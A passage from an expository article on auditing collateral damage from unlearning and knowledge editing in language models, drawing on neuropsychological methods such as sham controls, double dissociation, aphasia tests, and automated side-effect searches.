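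A third control, the closest to a true sham, ran the full editing procedure but trained each fact towards another fact's answer. After 100 edits with a more aggressive version of LoRA, the spread narrowed to 0.45 of its original value in the real runs and 0.49 in the shuffled runs. Because these results were so similar, Anand treated the narrowing as an artifact of the fine-tuning and left it out of the main results. An auditor should still count it as collateral damage, because the user gets the damaged model whatever the cause. The developer can infer from the sham that the training method needs fixing, rather than the choice of facts.

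Sham edits have limits as controls. After 1,000 edits, the shuffled control had damaged the model too badly to serve as a comparison, so the results in the table rely mainly on the random-noise control, which does not repeat the editing procedure. A sham can also have an effect of its own. *Where a New Concept Must Enter* (2026) describes a placebo edit to a model that works with both text and images, in which each new concept received the internal address of another. The edited model did worse than the unedited one at producing the right concept because it now produced images of the wrong one.

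One sham is also too few, because results vary between removal runs. With three shams, a real removal that was no different from them would still have a 1 in 4 chance of showing the largest loss. Lowering that chance to 1 in 20 takes 19 shams, which is practical for a small model but not for a large one. With only a few shams, a developer can tell whether the real loss is far outside their range, but not much more.

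How much results vary between runs depends on the model and the method. Anand repeated the gentle LoRA edits three times on Mistral 7B, changing only the order of the same 1,000 facts, and the harm differed more than threefold. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) applied unlearning once to each of five copies of a small Llama model trained from different random seeds. With some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores for both forgetting and retained ability covered nearly the whole possible range. A paired test on one copy can show that this copy is damaged, which is enough for a developer about to release it, but showing that a method causes damage requires repeating the removal.

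### Choosing which drops to believe

An auditor who runs 40 paired tests on a model faces the same risk of false alarms as a psychologist who gives 40 tests. The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so only results with $p$ below 0.00125 count. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real losses.

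False discovery control accepts some false alarms and limits their share. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor first chooses $q$, the share of flagged results that may be false on average, and sorts the $m$ $p$-values from smallest to largest. The next step is to find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest. The auditor then flags the tests with the $k$ smallest values. Suppose that $m$ is 40, $q$ is 5%, and only five tests have $p$-values below 0.05.

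| Rank | $p$-value | Limit at this rank | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00125 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.0020 | 0.00250 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00375 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 0.00500 | No |
| 5 | 0.0300 | 0.00625 | No |

The Bonferroni correction would have flagged only the first, and an uncorrected 5% level would have flagged all five. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones. Tests that cover related subjects are more likely to be positively correlated than independent.

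In an audit, missing a loss may be worse than raising a false alarm, and a model, unlike a patient, can be retested without fatigue. The auditor can therefore start with a loose threshold, even the uncorrected 5% level, and retest each flagged ability with new questions. If nothing was wrong with any of the 40 abilities, two would fail the first round on average, and any would fail the second in only about one audit in ten. The questions have to be new because the model would give nearly the same answers to the old ones, which would repeat the false alarm.

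Singh stresses that failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equivalent. In the earlier example, a model that had lost 21 points would have passed the 50-question test. To rule out damage, the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then ask enough questions to exclude a larger one.

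## Telling a specific loss from general decline, and a lasting loss from a temporary one

A paired test can show that a model got worse at ordinary virology after a removal. The loss may be specific to virology, or the model may have become slightly worse at everything, most of all on hard questions. In the first case, the developer needs to protect virology, perhaps by adding it to the retain set. In the second, a gentler removal method would help more. Psychologists face the same two possibilities when a patient does badly on a test, and they also have to find out whether the loss will last.

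### Single and double dissociation

A dissociation occurs when damage impairs one ability but spares a comparable one. In a single dissociation, a patient does badly on one test and normally on another. In a double dissociation, a second patient with different damage shows the opposite pattern. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension.

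A single dissociation, in which a patient passes one test and fails another, is weak evidence of a specific loss because the failed test may just be harder. A general weakness can lower scores a lot on hard items and hardly at all on easy ones. *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) reports that switching off any single unit in a small network that repeats words caused more errors on made-up words than on real ones. The network may have separate routes for the two kinds of word, or made-up words may simply be harder for it.

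A double dissociation rules out that explanation. Suppose that both tests, X and Y, depend on a single ability $q$, and that neither score ever falls as $q$ rises. If patient 1 does better than patient 2 on test X, then

$$X_1 > X_2 \;\Rightarrow\; q_1 > q_2 \;\Rightarrow\; Y_1 \ge Y_2$$

so patient 1 must do at least as well on test Y. If patient 1 in fact does worse on Y, the two tests can't both depend on $q$ alone. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version of this. The argument uses only which patient did better on each test, so it holds even if one test is much harder than the other.

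A double dissociation does not show that the two abilities occupy separate parts of the brain, an assumption critics of the method have attacked for decades. Plaut and Shallice showed in 1993 that graded damage to a small network with no separate modules can produce opposite deficits. An auditor can accept this limit because the aim is to find out what the model lost, not where the model stored it.

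### Naming a face and recognising it

Surgery on the left and right temporal lobes is a well-studied test case. Among the epilepsy patients Drane and colleagues compared, open surgery on the side dominant for language mostly harmed naming, while open surgery on the other side mostly harmed recognition of famous faces, which is close to a double dissociation.

Rice, Caswell and colleagues (2018) found a less clear pattern in a later study, *The Roles of Left Versus Right Anterior Temporal Lobes in Semantic Memory*. They tested 20 patients after surgery on the left, 20 after surgery on the right, and 20 healthy people. To count as recognising a face without naming it, a patient had to give specific information about the person. "A TV presenter" was too vague for the British entertainer Cilla Black. In a separate test, patients had to pick out the famous face from among three similar strangers.

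| Test | After left surgery | After right surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Naming famous faces | Less accurate than healthy people and the right-surgery group | Less accurate than healthy people |
| Recognising the same faces | Less accurate than healthy people | Equally impaired |
| Picking the famous face from strangers | Slower than healthy people | Slower, and less accurate than both other groups |

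Recognition scored this way did not separate the two groups. Patients with left surgery did worse at naming, while those with right surgery did worse at picking out the famous face, so difficulty alone can't explain the results. But Rice and colleagues found the weakness after right surgery less consistently than the one after left surgery, and surgeons had removed about 70% more tissue on the right. *The impact of bilateral versus unilateral anterior temporal lobe damage* (Rouse, Ramanan and colleagues, 2024) found minimal differences between 10 patients with left surgery and 7 with right. Most likely both sides contribute to knowledge of people, with the left somewhat more important for retrieving names.

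Comparing left-sided with right-sided surgery matters because naming a person depends on recognizing them. According to *Neurophysiological evidence for crossmodal (face-name) person-identity representation*, many patients can give a person's profession but not the name, while nobody had described a patient who could name a face but knew nothing else about the person. A study of left-sided surgery alone would therefore have found only a single dissociation, which could arise simply because names are the hardest thing to retrieve.

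When researchers have only one kind of damage to study, they can at least match the difficulty of the tests. Rice and colleagues asked patients to choose a synonym from three words and, in an equally difficult test, the nearest of three numbers. Both surgical groups were slower than healthy people by similar amounts on the two tests, which looks like general decline. The left-surgery group also made more mistakes on the synonyms but not on the numbers, which is better evidence of a specific loss. Rouse and colleagues used famous landmarks in the same way, to check whether a patient who could not match faces to names had trouble only with people.

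Patients' complaints are an unreliable guide to how specific a loss is. *Modality-Specific and Multimodal ‘Associative’ Forms of Face and Voice Recognition Disorders* describes a patient, P.V., with extensive damage to the right temporal lobe after an infection. P.V. complained of being unable to identify people by their faces, but had no such complaint about voices. In tests, P.V. could tell faces apart normally but was severely impaired at recognising both faces and voices.

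### Comparing two removals

Removing a capability makes a single lesion, so on its own it can produce only a single dissociation. A sham edit on an unrelated target adds a second lesion. Suppose one copy of a model loses hazardous virology and another loses the history of a medieval kingdom. Suppose also that the auditor has chosen questions on which the original model scores 80% in both subjects.

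| Model | Ordinary virology | Other medieval history |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| After removing hazardous virology | 62% | 78% |
| After removing one kingdom's history | 78% | 64% |

Each removal did most of its damage close to its own target. If the virology score had also fallen to 62% after the history removal, the more likely explanation would be that virology is fragile in this model and that any removal of this kind would damage it.

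Large models can show such crossed patterns clearly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models of 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Before any disruption, average scores in the four areas were similar, between 81% and 85%. For each task, the researchers disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most to it and tested the model on all the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same area and 2.5% on tasks in other areas. Disrupting the neurons behind language tasks had the most selective effect, lowering accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% elsewhere.

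These results show that damage to a model can be highly specific, but Han and colleagues had picked the neurons for their effect on one task. Unlearning methods change weights much less precisely, so a developer should not expect them to cause such specific damage.

Comparing the sizes of two drops directly is a risky substitute for the second removal. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) damaged one part of a model at a time and tested whether reading or writing suffered more. It measured how far each lesion moved the model's predictions overall, to avoid confusing severe damage with specific damage. Even so, it withdrew its index for comparing the two abilities because the result depended on the arbitrary scales of the two scores. It also withdrew a second statistic because a term common to both scores explained it. A crossed pattern avoids the problem of scales because it only requires knowing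 which model did better on each test.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

Even if a model's score drops only on virology questions, the model may not have lost its knowledge of virology. It can also fail a question because it refuses, produces garbled output, or doesn't answer in the required format.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) shows how much the answer format can affect a score. A model unlearned with RMU, the method that disturbs activations, answered multiple-choice questions with a valid letter only 40% of the time. The other responses were refusals, explanations or gibberish. About 40% of the valid answers were correct, so if an auditor counted the invalid responses as wrong, the model would score about 16%. Guessing among four options would score 25% on average, so a score that low is a sign that something other than missing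 knowledge is involved.

Some recent studies record the causes separately. *GONE* (2026) counts refusals by searching for typical phrases. *BLADE* (2026) has a judge rate each answer about retained knowledge from 0 to 2 for accuracy and again for coherence. An answer that scores 0 for accuracy and 2 for coherence is fluent but false, while one that scores 0 on both is broken text. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) sorts answers into correct recall, plausible but false content, and a third class that combines fabrication with incoherence. That third class is too broad for an audit of side effects, because a model that invents a drug interaction needs a different repair from one that repeats a single word.

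### Asking for one fact by several routes

An auditor can also separate the causes by asking for the same fact in different ways. To test whether a model knows that the measles vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, the auditor can ask what the vaccine contains, give four answers to choose from, ask in Spanish, or pose a longer problem about which vaccines to postpone for a patient whose immune system is severely weakened. The longer problem requires the model to use the fact without being asked for it.

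The longer problem needs a control, because a model could also fail it through poor reasoning. If the model succeeds once the auditor states the fact in the problem, it probably lacked that knowledge. For the multiple-choice version, the auditor can compare the probabilities the model gives to the four letters, which works even if the model would have written something other than a letter. The table shows what to expect when each cause acts alone.

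| Cause | Free answer | Multiple choice, by probability | Another language | Longer problem, fact supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Fluent but wrong | Near chance | Wrong | Correct |
| Refusal | Declines | Often correct | May answer | May still decline |
| Garbled output | Gibberish | Sometimes correct | Sometimes correct | Often gibberish |
| Wrong format | Correct when a person reads it | Correct | Correct when a person reads it | Correct when a person reads it |

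Real results will often be mixtures. A model may also have partly lost a fact, so it can recognise the answer but not produce it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) tested this with four question formats. On knowledge the models were supposed to keep, performance fell most on fill-in-the-blank questions, less on true-or-false questions, and least on multiple-choice questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that the choice between multiple-choice and open questions could decide whether an unlearning method appears to work.

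To compare the two formats, the auditor has to allow for guessing. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \quad\text{so that}\quad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A model that scores 70% on four-option multiple choice can recognise about 60% of the answers, after correcting for guessing. If it gets only 20% right when it has to write the answers, it has lost much of its ability to recall what it can still recognise.

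A correct answer in another language shows that the model still holds the fact in some form. The failure in the first language still counts as a loss, and Farashah and colleagues found losses in Farsi that hardly appeared in English. The auditor should also confirm that the original model could answer by each route, because otherwise a failure after the removal can't be attributed to it.

Another check does not require the model to write an answer. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) measures the loss a model assigns to the correct answer before and after unlearning, and groups the questions by whether the original model knew the answer. This loss should stay the same or fall on knowledge the model is meant to retain. A rise can show that knowledge is weakening before the model starts to answer incorrectly.

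### Aphasia tests on damaged models

Clinicians have detailed tests for sorting language failures, and an auditor could borrow them if damaged models failed the way patients do. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested whether they do on five models of about 1 billion weights from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. They lesioned four kinds of matrix in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward module.

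The damaged models then answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a written test adapted from a clinical one. The battery covers connected text, word comprehension, sentence comprehension, and repetition. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each answer for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or missing function words. In total, Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 outputs from 2,528 lesions.

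Feed-forward lesions caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers and attention lesions in 56.8%, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage more often led to unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage more often reduced fluency and caused errors that resemble confused speech sounds. The difference remained when the researchers compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so one kind of damage is not just a milder version of the other. However, the overall distance between the two profiles was only 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 when the whole matrix was set to zero, which is far too little to identify the damaged part from a few answers.

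Damage to early layers caused most of the problems with meaning and grammar, and damage in the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect.

To compare the models with people, Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 texts from a clinical archive in the same way. Of these, 5,000 came from people with one of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

| Symptom | Human texts | Model outputs |
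|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Part of the repetition comes from the test settings, because the models always wrote the most likely next token, which encourages loops. Symptoms also combined differently in human and model texts. In a subset that human experts had marked, 50 of 306 human texts and none of 255 model texts fitted a classical aphasia syndrome.

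Further training to follow instructions cut the number of symptoms by 81% without changing their mix much. Size had an even larger effect. In a model with 7 billion weights, detectable symptoms appeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. The larger model presumably had other ways to produce fluent text, and with only one layer damaged, it would have passed a fluency test.

### The case for closer parallels

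In January, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had reported a closer match with patients. The researchers used OLMo, an ordinary language model, and OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. They trained copies of the models on transcripts from patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia and noted which units contributed most to that training. They then damaged up to 2% of those units in the original models.

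The outcome measure was a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, scored out of 100. Targeted damage lowered the score more than random damage of the same size. Some answers also resembled the intended type of aphasia. When the researchers asked the models how they were today, OLMoE with Broca damage replied only "Yes", and OLMo with Wernicke damage replied "You are not an AI model."

This is weaker evidence of a parallel than it first appears. Wang and colleagues chose the units for their role in imitating patients, so some of the resemblance is built in. A lower total shows that the targeted units mattered more for language than random ones, but a single total cannot show a dissociation. Broca and Wernicke damage produced similar totals in the ordinary model. The clinical cut-off for aphasia, 93.8, is also hard to apply because the undamaged models scored only 93.97 to 94.82.

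*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested whether such resemblances carry over to new questions. The study searched 11 models for sets of attention heads whose removal would make a story or a set of instructions look aphasic to an automatic classifier, and succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. But when the models damaged to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia answered other prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The loss that looked specific on the original task was a general decline on other tasks. Across all the successful lesions, the median score on 15 short questions fell from 8.5 to 4.

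That study also needed a category with no clinical counterpart, "model scrambles", for answers containing loops, stray brackets or other garbled text. Human experts put 77 answers in this category. The study's classifier, which had been given examples of such text, identified 51 of them, while a general-purpose AI judge identified only 23. An auditor who relies on an AI judge should therefore test it on garbled answers too.

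The best evidence for a real parallel between damaged models and patients is that they tend to find the same items hard. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added random noise to the weights of LLaVA, a model that processes images, and had it name 175 pictures. They compared the results with those of 88 people with aphasia. For six of eight kinds of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning, the pictures that produced them in patients tended to produce them in the model (correlations of 0.32 to 0.50). The other two showed no significant correlation. Both are errors that depend on the sounds of words, which LLaVA does not process. But when failures to respond were excluded, the most frequent error on a picture was never the same for the patients and the model.

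The larger comparisons favour Roll and colleagues over Wang and colleagues, so an auditor should not rely on a clinical battery to identify the type of damage in an edited model. An auditor should borrow the clinicians' method but not their symptom lists or diagnoses. Separate scores, tests of matched difficulty and item-by-item comparisons work for any system that answers questions. A list of aphasia symptoms would miss most of what capability removal puts at risk, because a model can lose its knowledge of a whole subject and still write fluently about it.

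### Early and late deficits in patients

Surgeons see different deficit rates depending on when they test. Nassor and colleagues reviewed ten studies of awake glioma surgery and found early language deficits in 2.2% to 100% of patients. The 100% came from seven patients tested immediately after the operation. In studies that tested at about a week, the range was 2.2% to 22%. From three months onward, it was 0% to 47%. The 47% was the famous-faces result after damage to the uncinate fasciculus. The highest late rate for a whole group was 5.6%, which was one patient out of 18.

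These figures come from different hospitals that used different tests, so timing can't account for all of the variation. Nassor and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. One small study in the review followed the same ten patients. Six had a language deficit before surgery, eight a day after it, and five a month after it. The day-after result overstates the lasting harm, probably because of swelling. The five deficits at one month would look like harm from the surgery to anyone who didn't know that six patients had started with one.

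Most patients recovered within about three months, but one took two years. A deficit still present at three months is therefore likely, but not certain, to last.

A good early result can also fade. Martins and colleagues retested epilepsy patients who had been free of seizures since their surgery 10 or more years earlier. Of the 16 who had left-sided surgery and normal memory for stories beforehand, 11 still had normal story memory after one to four years, but only 3 did at the last test. The researchers suggest that the disease keeps progressing even without seizures.

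Comparing the two sides helps interpret this late decline. The table gives average story memory scores, in standard deviations from the norm for the patient's age.

| Side of surgery | Before | 1 to 4 years after | 10 or more years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1.13 | −1.18 | −1.81 |
| Right | −0.71 | −0.29 | −1.14 |

In the first few years, verbal memory improved only in the right-surgery group, as expected if left-sided surgery harms it. Later it declined in both groups, slightly more in the right-surgery group. This looks like a general decline rather than a delayed effect of removing tissue on the left. Without a comparison group of patients who had the same disease but no operation, we can't tell how much of the decline the surgery caused.

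### When a model's losses change

A model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so a loss that an auditor finds will last until then. A patient's losses can shrink as swelling goes down or grow as a disease progresses. Even the study that found the closest match between models and patients did not find a reliable match in how they change over time. Yang and colleagues tested 68 patients repeatedly, and the patients' improvement did not reliably correspond to a lower level of simulated damage in the model.

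After a removal, developers may fine-tune the model for a new use, compress it to save money, or remove something else. Any of these changes can restore a lost ability or make a loss worse.

When fine-tuning restores an ability, the model may never have fully lost it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that unlearned models often give wrong answers while much of the information remains recoverable from their activations, and that further training can bring it back. The study covers only the targeted knowledge, but neighbouring knowledge that fails in the same way might also return. If it does, testing the model's answers can't show whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* raises this problem about tests that fine-tune the model. The distinction doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know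 whether the model can help a medical student.

A symptom can disappear without the model recovering, so an auditor who checks only for the symptom can wrongly record a cure. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes an attempt to undo its lesions by adjusting the damaged models' activations. The adjustments removed the aphasia-like pattern in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the resulting answers were scrambled text. Random adjustments removed the pattern almost as well.

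Dutta and colleagues found that compression mostly changes answers the model was unsure of, so it could deepen a loss that was too small to notice. If unlearning has made the model less sure about ordinary virology without yet changing its answers, the model could pass its audit and then fail after compression. This follows from how compression works, and a developer can test it by compressing the original model in the same way. Suppose the virology scores are as follows.

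| Model | Before compression | After compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 79% |
| Unlearned | 78% | 70% |

Compression alone lowers the score by 1 point and unlearning alone lowers it by 2, but together they lower it by 10. The extra 7-point loss appears only when the two are combined, so testing each step separately would not have shown it.

The effects of repeated removals can add up in a similar way. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit's protection of other facts weakened as the number of edits grew. A company that handles deletion requests may keep editing the same model for months, so a result from the first removal is weak evidence of the model's state after the fiftieth.

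The main audit should therefore test the version users will get, after every planned change and with the same compression and settings. The auditor should compare that version with the original model, since comparing it only with the previous version could miss small losses that add up over several steps. If the developer has kept the intermediate versions, asking each one the same questions will show which step caused a loss.

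## Searching for losses nobody predicted

A test battery can reveal only the losses that its designers thought to test for. A standard memory test detected H.M.'s severe memory loss as soon as someone gave him one. Some patients with frontal lobe damage are harder to assess because they pass all the usual tests.

### An accountant with normal test results

Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described the best-known of these patients, E.V.R., in 1985. Loring and Meador (2006) retell his case in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*. E.V.R. was a successful accountant of 35 when surgeons removed a large tumour that pressed on the underside of both frontal lobes. He returned to work after three months, but soon left to go into business with a former colleague and lost all his savings. Later employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation, and two marriages ended. He spent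 some whole days shaving and washing his hair, and compared brands and prices at length before buying even a small item.

Two years after the operation, his verbal IQ was 120 and his memory quotient 140. He also did well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Psychologists often use it to look for frontal lobe damage. One evaluation concluded that his problems were emotional rather than neurological.

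E.V.R. even gave sensible answers to invented social dilemmas. Eslinger and Damasio concluded that he still knew how to behave, but that real situations did not bring this knowledge to mind. An examiner who asks a test question alerts the patient to a problem that needs solving, but nobody alerted E.V.R. when he chose a business partner.

### Errands under rules

In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess gave three patients with frontal injuries a test closer to daily life than standard tests. In their Multiple Errands Test, the patient goes out shopping and has to buy certain items, write down some information and get to a particular place without breaking a set of arbitrary rules. An examiner watches and records every broken rule and forgotten errand. Each errand is easy, but the patient has to organise them. *Developing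 and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* explains that standard tests rarely require anyone to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks.

All three patients had severe difficulty with this test and with a second one that also combined several simple tasks. They typically spent too long on one task. Yet all three had scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two had done well on other tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation, and argued that the patients could not return to an earlier intention unless something in front of them prompted it.

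The neurologist Marsel Mesulam suggested in 1986 that a psychologist's office supplies the structure that such patients lack elsewhere. Burgess, Alderman and colleagues (2009) thought the problem lay more with the tests, which leave out abilities such as multitasking and remembering to do something later. If they are right, psychologists can watch what goes wrong in a patient's daily life, design a test for it, and give it in the office. This would avoid the main drawbacks of testing patients on real errands. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* notes that such errands take time and money, need the consent of local businesses, and are hard to repeat in the same way elsewhere.

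Nobody knows how common such patients are. Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, screened more than 20,000 search results and found only 28 relevant documents, many of which relied on the same few case studies from 1936 to 1986. There are newer cases, such as an architect with frontal damage described in *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex*, who scored average or better on a wide range of tests but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

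### What other people notice

People who knew a patient before the injury can notice changes that no test covers. The railway foreman Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through his frontal lobes in 1848. Loring and Meador recount that a Harvard surgeon, Henry Bigelow, examined him and judged him quite recovered in body and mind. But Gage's employers found him so changed that they would not give him his job back. His own doctor did not report this change in print until 1868. Of the 14 earlier mentions of Gage in American medical journals, 11 relied on Bigelow, and none described a change in behaviour.

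Relatives' reports are especially useful when patients underestimate how much help they need or speak well enough to hide their difficulties. But relatives and carers can be wrong too. M.B.'s carers thought she had greatly improved after the operation that destroyed her memory. A relative's report is therefore a reason to test an ability, but it is not enough on its own to conclude that the patient has lost it.

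The nearest equivalent for a language model is a report from its users. Before releasing an unlearned model, a developer could give it to a few biology teachers who had used the original and ask them what is worse. The developer could also give the model a long task with several parts, such as planning a week of lessons on infectious disease within a budget and returning at the end to a point set aside at the start. Either method could reveal a problem that the test battery does not cover, though not exactly which ability the model had lost.

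### Using one model to describe how two others differ

People can read only a limited number of answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison between an original model and an altered one. Two other language models read the answers, one as a describer and one as a judge.

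1. Sort a large set of prompts into topics.
2. Have the original and altered models answer every prompt under the same settings.
3. Show the describer about 20 answers from each model on one topic, and ask how they differ in content.
4. Test the description blind. The judge reads the description and a single answer to a prompt that the describer has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model.
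5. Keep the descriptions that help the judge tell the models apart better than chance, with false discovery control at 5%.

The AUC again measures how well the judge does. Here it is the probability that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the altered model. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Pope and colleagues first checked whether the method could find changes they had planted. They instructed a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with a given trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism. They tested 36 traits, four times each, and looked for each trait only in topics unrelated to it. At least one description identified the trait in every run, and on average 65% of topics produced a description that did. The descriptions' AUC averaged 0.94 on the topic that produced them and 0.88 on other topics.

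Some traits were much harder to find than others. A wish to influence the world came up in 88% of topics, but opposition to LGBTQ rights came up in only 10%, probably because the model tended to avoid expressing it. Support for gun rights came up in 46%, since only prompts on related matters revealed it. Lost knowledge is likely to resemble the gun-rights case, because it affects only answers that need it.

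### What the search found in altered models

The group then tested three real changes: training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's written reasoning, making ten edits to Llama 3 8B with ROME, and making Llama 2 7B forget Harry Potter. They used three sets of prompts. Persona contains questions about whether the model would make various statements about values and personality. BOLD contains the opening words of Wikipedia sentences, for example about actors or religions, for the model to complete. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

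| Change | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The ROME result included a side effect that hardly anyone would have thought to test for. One of the ten edits changed a man's last place of residence to Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another changed someone else's to Tajikistan. The edited model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and described film actors as political exiles or prisoners. On a conventional version of the Persona test, which measures only the probability of answering yes or no, the average change was about 1.5 percentage points. Pope and colleagues suspect that the content of the edits affected the model's other answers. A sham edit with facts about other countries would test this, because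 if they are right, the model should bring up those countries instead.

The model trained to forget Harry Potter did worse at completing sentences about people and other entities. Its completions more often contained blanks, requests for the user to supply the missing words, or vague or false statements. None of the descriptions from BOLD mentioned Harry Potter. The highest AUC was 0.644, for sentences about religious denominations, where the original model tended to give names and dates.

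Pope and colleagues call this damage mild. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, because the judge rated 400 answers for each description, which makes the typical chance error in the AUC about 0.03. But the AUC measures how easily the judge can tell two models apart, which is a poor guide to how much either has lost. Suppose the altered model fails completely on a share $f$ of the prompts and answers the rest as before. A judge that spots every failure and guesses on the rest would reach

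$$\text{AUC} = f \times 1 + (1-f) \times 0.5 = 0.5 + \frac{f}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.644 could therefore mean complete failure on 29% of the prompts, or a slight vagueness in most answers.

The same formula limits what the zero on Persona can show. By the group's approximation, with 135 descriptions to test and few real differences among them, a difference needs an AUC of about 0.62 to have an 80% chance of passing the test. To reach that, a model would have to fail completely on about a quarter of a topic's prompts. A model that failed on one prompt in ten would reach only 0.55, and the loss would probably go undetected.

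The Harry Potter result also depended on the judge. Ten of the 200 descriptions passed with the original judge, but when Pope and colleagues repeated the search with two other judges, only one passed with one judge and two with the other. These lower counts don't invalidate the original result, which was similar across three runs, because a weak judge can easily miss a real difference but is much less likely to score well on blind, unseen answers by accident.

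### Comparing features inside the models

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, compared the models' activations instead of their answers. Their method, MNEME, uses a crosscoder, which is a small network trained on the activations of both models as they process the same text. The crosscoder has to describe both sets of activations with one shared list of about 100,000 features, using only a few of them at a time. For each token, it gives feature $j$ a single strength $z_j$, but it has a separate vector $d_j$ for each model:

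$$a_{\text{orig}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{orig}}, \qquad a_{\text{alt}} \approx \sum_j z_j\, d_j^{\text{alt}}$$

Here $a$ stands for a model's activations at one layer. If a feature's vector is much shorter in the altered model, the change has weakened that feature. A language model then reads the texts that activate the feature most strongly and describes what they share, and this description is given a short label such as "chemistry". The method predicts damage in the subjects whose features have changed. An outside auditor could use it with general text instead of the forget set, but would need access to both models' activations.

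Kassem and colleagues tried this on three models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge with RMU, comparing the predictions with the MMLU subjects in which each model had got worse. MNEME's accuracy was 96% for a Llama model with 3 billion weights, 98% for Zephyr 7B and 92% for Llama 3 8B. Picking subjects at random gave 47%. GPT-4o guessed from the topic of the removal, and its accuracy varied by model but stayed well below MNEME's.

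These figures are less impressive than they look, because accuracy also counts correct predictions of no damage. If only two of MMLU's 57 subjects had got worse, a method that always predicted no damage would be 96% accurate. Comparing a method with random guessing doesn't reveal this problem, since random guessing scores about 50% however many subjects are affected.

In another experiment, Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and used MNEME to predict which subject scores would drop on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MNEME was 92.2% accurate, compared with 46.2% for GPT-4o's guess and 50% for random picking. But the paper also reports that random picking raised no false alarms, which is possible only if every subject scored was damaged. MNEME did raise some false alarms, so its accuracy must have been measured on a different mix of subjects. A fairer comparison is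 the share of damaged subjects each method found, which was 63% for MNEME, 46.2% for GPT-4o and 50% for random picking.

In a third experiment, on a model fine-tuned with ordinary instructions, GPT-4o's guess was slightly more accurate than MNEME (94.1% compared with 92.9%). Kassem and colleagues also acknowledge that the feature labels can be wrong, that general text may miss narrow subjects, and that a changed feature does not prove what caused a loss. MNEME can suggest subjects to test, but an auditor should not skip a subject just because its features look unchanged.

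### Trivial differences and missing prompts

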